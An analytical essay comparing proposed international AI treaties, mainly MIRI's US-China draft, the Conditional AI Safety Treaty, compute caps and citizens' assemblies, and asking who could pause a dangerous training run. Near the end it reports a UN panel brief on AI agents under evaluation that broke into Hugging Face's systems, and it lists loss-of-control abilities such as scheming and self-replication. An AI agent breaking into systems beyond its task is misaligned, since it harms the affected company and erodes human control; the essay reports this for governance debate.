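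A government can veto a decision at any time and need not give reasons. The run stays paused until the United States vetoes the pause, so the default is caution. If the technical body later decided that the model was safe, China could veto that decision and keep the run stopped. The United States might then veto the original pause, and the draft has no rule for which veto would prevail.

China has the most leverage before training starts, when it can block the run by refusing to sign. Once it has signed, it depends on American restraint. Because inspectors can demand changes, a cautious Chinese inspector could insist that the company divide the run into stages, each needing a new signature. That would let China stop a run partway through, though American inspectors would probably demand the same of Chinese companies.

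France, which would be outside the Council, could not veto a pause of a French training run. It would have to persuade Washington or Beijing to veto the pause.

### Disputes and protective actions

After an American veto, China could complain under Article XI. The United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the veto came one day after the pause and China complained at once, the company would finish training about two days before the answer was due.

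The Council could then rule that the United States had violated the agreement and require it to accept extra monitoring or give up hardware. But the consensus rule applies to all "proactive" decisions. The draft does not define that term, but it almost certainly includes a finding of violation, so the United States would have to agree to a ruling against itself. MIRI describes the Council as a possible neutral arbitrator in disputes, but while the Council has only two members, it can be neutral only in disputes that involve neither of them.

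China would also struggle to show a violation. Both inspectors approved the run, the company stayed below the banned level, and the United States used a veto the agreement gives it. China could still rely on Article I, which forbids countries to permit activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, but the two governments would have to agree on what that phrase meant.

Article XII allows a single country to act without a ruling from the Council. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement may take "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Unless time is short, the country should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over, and the other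 members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but China could block a ruling against itself, just as the United States could block one in a dispute over the veto.

China would face one obstacle under Article II. The article presumes that developers are trying to build superintelligence if they train without authorisation and exceed the limits. The Texas company has done neither, so China would have to make its case with other evidence, such as the test results that Article X entitles it to see.

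Article XII is the best defence of the veto. American officials would know that China had the same alarming test results and that China could respond without anyone's approval. A government that expects sabotage or an air strike may decide to leave a pause in place. Scher and colleagues consider this deterrence central to the agreement, and wrote it into the text because they think clear threats work better than vague ones. They also point out that no agreement can prevent a country from defending itself.

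With this deterrent, a disputed finding about one model could turn into a military crisis. The deterrent is also weakest when a neutral ruling would be most useful. If the test results are ambiguous, the host government may honestly believe the model is safe while its rival believes it is unsafe, and neither could turn to another body with the power to decide.

### The version published with the book

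MIRI had already published a different arrangement in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), modelled on the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Each member country would have one vote in a Conference of the Parties. A fifteen-member Executive Council would oversee a Technical Secretariat. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats on the Executive Council but no vetoes, and the Conference would elect the other ten members.

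| Matter | Book version | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council decisions | Majority for most; two-thirds to appoint or dismiss the Director-General | Consensus of the United States and China |
| Permission to train between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Granted if the agency does not respond within 30 days, unless it asks for more time | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Pausing a worrying run | Agency | Technical body |
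| Cancelling a pause against the staff's wishes | Probably a Council majority | The United States or China alone |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Council majority | Both governments |
| Information on declared runs | Secret unless the agency determines that a run breaks the treaty | Shared with the United States and China |
| Amendments | Fail if any member country objects | Consensus of the two governments |

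The pause clause is almost identical in the two versions, but its effects would be very different. Under the book version, the United States would need eight votes to overturn the pause in Texas if all fifteen Council members attended. An emergency cut in the ban could also remain in force despite American opposition, because the Council would decide by majority if it failed to reach consensus within 24 hours.

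The earlier text is weaker before training begins, because a run could go ahead without approval if an understaffed agency missed its deadline. The later draft requires the developer to wait for two signatures.

The secrecy rule would have protected companies' secrets, but it also would have required each great power to trust the agency's staff to watch the other. The agency could tell member countries about a declared run only if it determined that the run broke the treaty, and then it had to give all of them enough information to judge for themselves. A run can be alarming without breaking any rule, so China might never have learned why the agency paused the one in Texas.

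### Why the drafters chose two governments

The notes to the book version had already warned that a centralised agency requires more trust between countries, and suggested that the United States and China could start with a narrow agreement and bring in others later. The November draft adopted this approach and left much of the verification to the two countries' own intelligence services. MIRI's researchers described the change as a move away from a highly centralised authority.

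Scher and colleagues defend the new design mainly on grounds of power. They estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years, even without enforcement elsewhere. Neither government is likely to let an international staff close its most important laboratories, so an agreement without vetoes might never be reached. The American and Soviet missile treaties, under which each side checked the other, are precedents.

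The agreement is also meant to change quickly. A technical body can act without waiting for a conference, and two governments can amend the text faster than a hundred could. This advantage would shrink if the Council grew, because every new member would get a veto. In the MIRI summary, the Council consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two countries, which suggests that enlarging it is not a priority.

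The vetoes also protect the ban. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is part of the agreement, so it applies without anyone having to find that a model is dangerous, and neither government can veto it. If one of them wanted to raise the limit to help its own companies, the other could veto the increase. Scher and colleagues say this makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure to relax the rules, and they are right about the largest training runs.

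But the same rule makes it hard to tighten the limits as training methods improve. A government that wanted more capable models could block every reduction. The research ban is meant to keep training methods from improving, but MIRI's researchers admitted after publication that they did not yet have good answers about its details.

The draft could fix the worst problem with the pause, and keep most of the political advantages, by letting a pause order stand for thirty days unless both governments vote to lift it. The two governments would have that month to examine the model, and the host government would keep its veto afterward. The Director-General can already make emergency changes for the same period, so this would require little more of either government than the draft already does.

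Some readers doubted that a superpower would sign even the existing text. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had rejected an American plan to put nuclear weapons under United Nations control after the Second World War. Before leaving MIRI's agreement, a country would have to give a year's notice and either disable its large chip clusters or remove them from its territory. The drafters replied that they were imagining a world whose leaders already feared superintelligence. In that world, a country that stayed out would lose access to AI chips or risk having other countries disrupt its projects. These assumptions make the draft more coherent but no likelier to be adopted soon, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

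### Getting out of the halt

Scher and colleagues describe how the halt might end, though critics have also said that the draft has no exit plan. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions after years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also need to agree that the research methods worked, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build the technology. An appendix describes two final stages, in which the world first solves the safety problems and then builds superintelligence.

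The articles contain none of this, and the appendix presents its stages as a hypothetical scenario. According to the commentary on the book version, the drafters deliberately left out a shared vision of what should follow a halt, because countries could agree to stop without one.

Defenders of the draft say this is enough. The Council can loosen the rules once developers present credible safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system will not cause serious harm. The defenders think better-informed people should write the criteria later. A government laboratory that needed more computing power for safety research could ask for it, and independent researchers could check whether the request was justified.

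The draft has a procedure for leaving the halt. The technical body can raise the limits if neither government objects, and the Council can amend the agreement. It can also permit larger runs for safety evaluations and for uses such as medicine. But the draft has no test for deciding when superintelligence has become safe to build, and no body responsible for declaring that it has. Without these, either government could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely. A country that was behind in AI when the halt began might have good reason to do so.

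The critics' more serious complaint is that the halt would slow the research needed to end it. They believe that more capable models would be useful as research assistants and as subjects for experiments, and that developers should keep building them as long as they can show that people remain in control. Scher and colleagues consider that too great a gamble, because models able to solve the hardest safety problems may already be too dangerous to use. A long halt makes sense if they are right, but if the critics are right, the vetoes could do real harm, because either government could block a large safety experiment that it suspected was a cover for building a better model.

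### The comparison with Plan A

Many of these critics prefer an approach known as Plan A. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, released the full version of the plan on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that its six authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. *AI 2040 Plan A* presents the approach as a recommendation. In its scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

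Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes an arms control deal under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI, so that neither had to worry about the other racing ahead. Frontier training centres would publish their methods, and several companies in several countries could reach similar levels of capability.

Supporters of Plan A worry that a thirty-year halt would give governments too many chances to abandon it. One reported that such agreements had often broken down in war games, but also saw ways to make leaving harder. Defenders of MIRI's draft replied that both plans begin by bringing the race under control, and that MIRI also expects superintelligence eventually. They doubted that a halt would be much harder to negotiate once governments had accepted the rest of Plan A.

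MIRI's draft is clearly more complete than Plan A on who has authority over triggers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it describes in detail how to make computing power visible to governments but has "No Actual Decision Procedures". MIRI's draft identifies who can approve a run, who can pause it and who can cancel the pause, although its answer on who can cancel the pause is unsatisfactory.

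But Plan A may have the stronger deterrent. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could hold kill switches for computing hardware that the other built after the deal. Each might also build new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. These measures are meant for a collapse of the deal and would be a crude way to stop one suspicious run, but they would give China a way to respond to an American veto without attacking US territory. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches as an option for making withdrawal harder, but left them out to keep such measures to a minimum.

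Both plans depend on officials in Washington and Beijing who can understand a test result and act on it quickly. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither has an institution with both the ability to test models and the political authority to act on the results. In both countries, the people who know most about testing often have little power. If the Texas run were paused tomorrow, the officials deciding whether to veto the order might have to rely on the company's advice about its own model.

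## The case for national safety institutes and scientific panels

MIRI's draft leaves the final decision on a worrying model to two governments. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, would give that decision to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models. Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, member countries would pause the development of a model once these institutes judged its risks unacceptable.

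The Iran dispute shows the appeal of this idea. If the IAEA's inspectors could have made the finding themselves, diplomats would have had less opportunity to delay it.

Public testers also have no product to sell. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from vendors they select. This is overstated, because the British and American institutes have tested some models before release, though with the companies' agreement.

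### A treaty built around the institutes

The Observatory first proposed its treaty in a 2024 article in *TIME*, which built on the if-then commitments that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had recommended earlier that year. Countries would halt all potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control, and the institutes would set that threshold. One reader objected that this left the crucial detail for later. The Observatory's Otto Barten accepted that others would have to work out when to pause.

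Scholefield and colleagues, including Barten, set out a fuller version in 2025, and Barten's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025) repeats its main provisions. The later version covers malicious use and other malfunctions as well as loss of control. Pauses are also decided one model at a time, whereas in the *TIME* version a single alarming model could stop a whole class of training runs. The institutes could therefore pause one company's model while a competitor kept training a similar one until that model was audited.

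The 2025 version starts with a compute threshold but does not propose a number. The institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count computation. They could add other measures if computation alone proved inadequate. Unlike Bilge's treaty, this one would not exempt an international laboratory.

Developers of models above the threshold would face audits of their models, their security and their governance. For the model audit, institutes or other public bodies would test the model during its development, at intervals the institutes approved. The testers would have much more access than a customer does, which could extend as far as having the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and retraining it to see what other people might get it to do.

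The interval between tests affects how soon the institutes learn what a model can do. In the ninety-day run described earlier, the model proved able to do AI research by itself on day 40. If the institutes had approved tests every thirty days, they would not have found out until day 60.

The security audit would check how well a company protects its model and code from thieves, who could strip out the safety filters. The governance audit would review how the company assesses risks and prepares for emergencies. It would also look for a "safety culture", an idea from the nuclear industry, where IAEA teams visit plants to read documents and interview staff. Accredited private firms could do both audits because they are less likely to require sensitive information. But under the recommendations, a pause depends only on the institutes' judgement of a model's risk. They do not specify what happens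 to a company whose model passes its tests but whose security is poor.

### What counts as unacceptable

The recommendations never define "unacceptable", so in practice the institutes would define it. They could ask a developer for a safety case showing that the risks stay below a stated level. The Observatory's publications give two example levels from nuclear power. The *TIME* article suggested a risk of losing control below 0.002% a year. Scholefield and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of keeping the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.01%, which is five times the *TIME* figure.

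Neither figure transfers easily to AI. Damage to a reactor's core is a regional disaster, while the treaty addresses the risk of human extinction. The total risk also depends on the number of models. If thirty models each carried an independent risk of 0.002% a year, the combined risk would be about 0.06% a year, or nearly 6% over a century. An institute that applied the limit to each model would therefore accept far more risk than one that applied it to the whole industry. Nobody can yet calculate such a probability for an AI model with any confidence, so the result would depend heavily on the institute's judgement.

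The text is also unclear about the burden of proof. Under one sentence, institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Under the next, countries should ensure a pause if the institutes determine that it does. If the tests on day 40 are ambiguous, the institutes will have neither been convinced that the model is safe nor determined that it is dangerous, so the run should stop under the first sentence but continues under the second.

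The first reading is safer and fits Miotti and Wasil's view that developers should supply evidence of safety. But it would also stop a harmless model whenever an institute lacked the staff to test it. The drafters would have to choose between these default rules before anyone could apply the treaty to a training run.

It is also unclear who can order a halt. The paper's abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but its recommendations give the member countries "ultimate responsibility" for pausing it. The recommendations are more specific. As worded, they have the institutes make the finding and the host government issue the halt order. They set no deadline for the order and give the developer no appeal. A government that ignored the finding would breach the treaty, but the run would continue.

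### When two institutes disagree

The recommendations refer to the institutes in the plural but include no voting rule. Suppose the network consists of its ten present members and a future Chinese institute. If the American institute tested an American model and considered the risk acceptable, but the British institute considered it unacceptable, the outcome would depend on a rule that nobody has written.

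| Possible rule | Does the American run stop? | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| One institute is enough | Yes | Every member, including the host's rivals |
| A majority decides | Only if five more institutes side with the British | Countries without leading AI companies, if they vote together |
| All must agree | No | The host's institute, which has a veto |
| The host's institute decides | No | The host's institute; the others can only advise |

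The paper's discussion of audits points towards the last rule. The most sensitive tests require deep access to a model and security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. Scholefield and colleagues conclude that the institutes would probably have to recognise one another's results. That would avoid duplicated work among institutes that trust each other, but it would not help with a dispute, because a British institute that had never examined a model's weights would have little basis for contradicting an American one that had.

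In 2024 the British and American institutes set a precedent for closer cooperation by jointly testing OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Scholefield and colleagues take this as evidence that public bodies can audit models and share what they learn. It is fair evidence, but the two governments are close allies, and no treaty required either to stop anything if the results were bad. Joint testing would be much harder for American and Chinese testers.

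### The institutes in late 2026

The institutes already have an international network, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to UK AISI (2026), its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator.

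The network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes its work fairly well. In July 2026 it published a guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Common methods would be useful under a treaty because two institutes that test a model in the same way are less likely to disagree about it. But a guide to testing gives the network no authority to rule on a particular model, so the treaty would have to create that authority.

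China is not a member. The *TIME* article listed China among the countries with safety institutes, but the 2025 paper reported that it had no official national institute, only five institutions that together did similar work. One of the five, the Shanghai AI Lab, also builds large models. Scholefield and colleagues accept that the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective, so China would have to choose or create a body to take part.

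The American institute is poorly equipped for the job. It is part of the Commerce Department, and its latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted only days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent body, became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

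By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its AI safety reports. In November, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center still had no permanent leader.

The center cannot order a halt. It has depended on companies' voluntary cooperation since the Biden administration, and in September 2026 President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact. A bill that a House committee advanced in June would establish the center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make the center more secure, but it would remain a testing office and still be far from having the power to stop a training run.

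The EU's member of the network, the AI Office, has more legal force behind it. It is part of the European Commission, which under Article 93 of the AI Act can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, and can fine it for refusing. Because this power applies to sales, a developer in California could leave the European market and keep training.

### Testers who work for governments

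Because the institutes are part of their governments, a rival state has good reason to doubt their findings. In a February statement about the network, NIST (2026) promised that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. That promise is normal for a government office but awkward for one that would have to declare an American company's best model too dangerous to finish.

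The institute's independence has weakened since then. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who had rejected a pause at the Security Council. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the institute's findings to suit the technology industry.

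Others see an advantage in the move, because officials close to the president may get more attention and more money. They have a point, since the treaty requires the government to carry out the pause, and a president is more likely to act on a warning from trusted staff than from an obscure office. But closeness helps only if the president wants to hear bad news, and it makes a reassuring result even less convincing to the Chinese government.

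The Observatory argues for the institutes on the grounds that they are public and therefore independent of the AI companies, which are mostly private. This is a good reason to prefer them to the companies' own testers, but it does little to reassure a government that is worried about another government.

A better reply would be to have institutes with opposing biases test the same model. An American institute has reasons to be lenient with American models, and a Chinese institute has reasons to be strict with them, so a result they agreed on would be credible. For this to work, at least one foreign institute would need the same access as the host's, and the run would have to wait while they disagreed. MIRI's draft similarly requires inspectors from both countries to approve a run before training starts. The host would worry about espionage, since a foreign tester with full access could try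 to copy the model. Restricting testers to machines inside the developer's building would reduce that risk but not remove it.

### Scientists who serve in a personal capacity

Another way to deal with national bias is to appoint experts who do not represent governments, as the United Nations has done with its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* without a vote. The Assembly appointed forty members, who serve in a personal capacity for three-year terms. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

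The panel assesses existing research. It must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments, and it can add short briefs on urgent subjects. The UN neither reviews nor approves its findings. That gives it more freedom than the UN's climate panel, whose member governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This approval is slow, but it makes the summary harder for governments to disown.

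The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. It covers seven domains, from the science of AI to the economy, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also points out that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. At the launch, Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

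This supports putting triggers well below the level of proven danger, but it does not identify a specific level. An official cannot use a general warning about AI to decide whether to stop a particular run. The reports are also annual, with the next due in time for a meeting in May 2027, so several consecutive ninety-day runs could start and finish between reports.

The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was faster and more specific. It covered an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, was able to pursue that goal and operated somewhere that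 let it do so. He said all three conditions had now been met in a real system. The brief found that stopping the incident did not ensure that people could reliably keep AI agents under control, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

The *International AI Safety Report* has a narrower scope. The British government commissioned it, Bengio chaired it, and contributors from 33 countries took part in the first edition, published in January 2025. Scholefield and colleagues draw on it for a list of abilities associated with loss of control, including scheming, autonomous self-replication, AI development and cyberattacks. Treaty drafters could use the list to decide what institutes should test for, but they would still have to set a threshold for each ability. The report's definition of a safety case leaves that decision to a regulator, who sets the maximum risk. The developer must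 then show that its product does not exceed it.

### From advice to a binding finding

The panel published its brief on 21 September 2026, the same day as the Finnish-led call for control of frontier AI. Bengio's statement about the three conditions was close to a finding that a dangerous form of AI behaviour had appeared, but no government had to act on it. If a treaty had required its members to halt similar systems whenever the panel reached that conclusion, the same statement, based on the same evidence and reasoning, would have stopped work in several countries.

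A panel can also have the power to alert a regulator to a model without deciding what happens to it. Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model that it suspects of posing a serious risk. The Commission may then investigate.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty comes closest to letting experts make binding findings, since countries are supposed to pause once the institutes have made their determination, but those experts work for governments. Neither MIRI's draft nor the agency proposals from OpenAI, PauseAI, Belfield, and Trager and colleagues give an independent scientific panel that power.

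The UN panel would need large changes to take on that power. It assesses published research and has no mandate to test unreleased models. Its remit excludes military AI, which the Observatory would ideally like its treaty to cover. The panel's forty scientists would also need a voting rule and a way to meet at short notice.

American consent would be harder to get. The panel can only give advice, but the United States still objected when the UN chose the members. It called the selection "nontransparent" and said it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian regimes, the Inquirer reported.

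International drug control offers a more modest arrangement. Under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, the World Health Organization assesses whether a drug is dangerous, and its assessment is "determinative as to medical and scientific matters". A commission of UN member states then votes on whether to control the drug, and may decline for economic or social reasons. An AI treaty could likewise have a panel decide whether a model can carry out AI research unaided, and governments decide whether to stop the training run. Governments could then not avoid the decision by disputing the test results, though they could still vote to let the run continue.

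## The case for decisions by member states or a citizens' assembly

The drug convention leaves the final vote to governments because banning a drug involves more than pharmacology. Deciding whether to stop an AI model also involves more than technical knowledge, since it requires weighing a risk of catastrophe against new medicines, jobs and military advantage. Being good at testing models gives nobody a special right to make that judgment for everyone else.

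Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Austin also cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, think AI is too important to leave to a few companies or a few powerful states, which would rule out MIRI's two-member Council.

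Most of the people an AI disaster would affect live in countries with no leading AI company. A treaty could represent them through their governments, or directly through an assembly of ordinary people chosen at random.

### A compute cap reviewed in Geneva

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a full treaty text that Wasil helped to draft. Article II requires each member to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues list 10²¹ FLOP for this treaty, but that figure is a lower limit, the Danger Threshold. Between the two thresholds, developers may proceed if they show that they are following "appropriate regulations and safeguards", such as outside audits.

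Article II also contains a capability trigger. Members must prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence however little computation they take to build. The treaty defines human-level AI as matching people "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". The leading models of 2026 arguably meet this definition already, and the treaty does not assign anyone to decide whether they do.

Under Article III, the yearly meeting in Geneva will "review the Moratorium Threshold". Under Article X, members will "discuss possible changes" to both thresholds. Neither article has a rule on who may propose a new number or what majority would adopt it. Under general treaty law, an amendment binds only the states that accept it unless the treaty provides otherwise. If a hundred members agreed to cut the limit to 10²³ FLOP and the United States refused, the old limit would probably still apply to it. The hundred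 members could reply that every member had already accepted that the thresholds "will be updated over time", but that clause gives no body the power to update them.

The conference might not keep this role for long. Article VI commits the members to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would be "responsible for adjusting" both thresholds. The agency could also lift the moratorium if there were "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely, so it would be judging its own competence. The treaty has no rules on who would run the agency or whether the conference could reverse its decisions.

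| Decision | Who takes it under the compute cap treaty |
|---|---|
| Setting the limit | The treaty text at first; the conference reviews it; later the agency adjusts it |
| Measuring | Each government, with independent evaluators if members agree on a protocol for them |
| Finding | Each government, for projects on its own territory |
| Ordering the halt | The host government, under an emergency plan it must test regularly |
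| Overruling | Nobody; governments in dispute negotiate or choose another peaceful method |

The members never vote on findings about particular models. Suppose the ninety-day run described earlier uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the Moratorium Threshold, and on day 40 the model proves able to do AI research by itself. The host government decides whether that makes the model "highly dangerous" and whether to stop the run. If the government does nothing, another member can report its suspicions to the UN Security Council, where a veto could block any action.

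The conference could still decide indirectly whether to ban the model. If it validly cut the Moratorium Threshold to 10²³ FLOP the following year, members would have to ban the finished model, because Article II covers possession and the treaty, unlike MIRI's draft, has no exemption for existing systems. If only one company's model lay between the old limit and the new one, diplomats voting on the threshold would in effect be voting on that model.

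The treaty takes effect sixty days after a second country ratifies it. Two countries could bring it into force quickly, but they could hardly claim to speak for everyone affected. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to ban superintelligence at once "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A ban lets governments act without waiting for a finding, but to enforce it, somebody must still decide which projects it covers.

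### Two limits and a procedure for lowering them

The compute cap treaty borrowed some of its principles from the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), Tolga Bilge's 2023 blueprint. TAISC sets a limit of 10²³ FLOP for everyone except a joint laboratory, which has a limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Member states don't have to argue over test results to apply these limits, but they also have no grounds under them to stop a model below the limits that behaves alarmingly.

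The higher limit is 250 times the lower one. If training keeps getting three times more efficient each year, then in about five years a developer could stay below the lower limit and match the capabilities of a model that now takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The power to change the limits would then matter more than their initial values.

The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for a similar treaty, whose core components include international compute thresholds, "a procedure to lower these over time" and a commission to monitor compliance. Because the procedure only lowers the thresholds, a government that wanted looser limits would have to renegotiate the treaty. The commission could run the procedure fastest, but it would then be writing the rules it enforces. A conference of states would be slower but would avoid that problem.

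### A convention first and protocols later

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. In 2024, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues proposed one for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They identified three challenges that may need international cooperation: sharing AI's benefits, managing its risks, and making legitimate decisions about how to govern it. Including the third makes fair representation one of the convention's purposes.

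A Protocol on AI Safety would help "governments and other relevant parties" to "prevent and mitigate severe AI risks to global public safety". A capability trigger would belong in this protocol. States join each protocol separately, so a country can join the convention without accepting the hardest obligations. The United States, for example, ratified the 1992 climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions.

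The ozone treaties show that a protocol can settle the voting questions that the compute cap treaty leaves open. The 1985 Vienna Convention contained few firm duties, but the Montreal Protocol followed two years later with limits on named chemicals. Any party can propose tightening a limit, and the secretariat circulates the proposal six months before the meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change normally binds every party six months after notification, including those that voted against it. The parties vote on the limit for a chemical, and national regulators apply it to individual factories.

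This fast procedure covers only chemicals already on the list. To add a new one, the parties must amend the protocol, and the amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI protocol built the same way could lower a compute threshold within a year or so. If researchers discovered a dangerous ability that the drafters had not listed, adding it would take much longer, and some countries might never accept the amendment.

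Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a hybrid convention that is broad in scope but has specific obligations from the start on issues where states already agree. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog recommends a framework convention and protocols for China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, so that obligations can grow as states agree on more. Both approaches make sense for reporting incidents or sharing test methods. They suit capability triggers less well, because governments are far from agreeing on a halt and the danger may arrive before they agree.

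### An assembly chosen by lot

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, doubts that governments are representative enough. In 2023 Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued in *Fortune* for governing AI with randomly selected citizens. *Scaling Laws* (Landemore, 2026), a podcast episode, argues against leaving decisions about AI's purpose and limits solely to elected officials, technical experts and companies.

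Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory puzzle in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each is tempted to leave for a hare when the others seem unreliable. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two governments, racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each government should then slow down if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Trustworthy information could therefore end the race without a world authority to force anyone to slow down.

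But if racing while the rival slows down is worth 5, each government does better by racing no matter what the other does, and information alone will not help. Landemore and Tang assume that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because the lead might ruin everyone, including the government that holds it. Governments that doubt this danger will assign different payoffs.

To solve the stag hunt, Landemore and Tang call for verification and "a witness that is credible to all parties". They argue that evaluators hired by AI companies, using thresholds the companies define, cannot reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The Chinese government might trust such an assembly more than an American agency, but the assembly's members would still need technical staff to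 tell them whether a company was keeping its commitments.

A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, set out more exactly what a global assembly would decide. The process has three tiers:

1. AI systems consult very large numbers of people and draft a global constitution for AI within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
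3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their results to a global citizens' assembly, which can "ratify, amend or supersede" the earlier drafts.

The constitution would cover what people want AI to do, what it must never do and who should govern it. It would have the same standing as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite but no court enforces. Landemore expects that countries that refused to take part would lose diplomatic credibility, and perhaps access to joint safety research and chip supplies.

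The assembly would therefore help set the limit but hold none of the other four powers. It might declare, for example, that no AI should design its successor without human approval. Governments would have to turn that principle into a test, and somebody else would have to run the test and stop the developer.

The first tier would also rely on the companies that the constitution is meant to restrain, since only they can reach a billion people quickly. Landemore accepts that the resulting draft would have limited legitimacy and that AI models tend to compress the world's moral diversity. The later tiers are meant to correct these problems, and the United Nations would convene the final assembly so that the companies would not own the result. These corrections depend on the later tiers taking place, but Landemore proposes starting with the fastest tier because there may not be time for the others.

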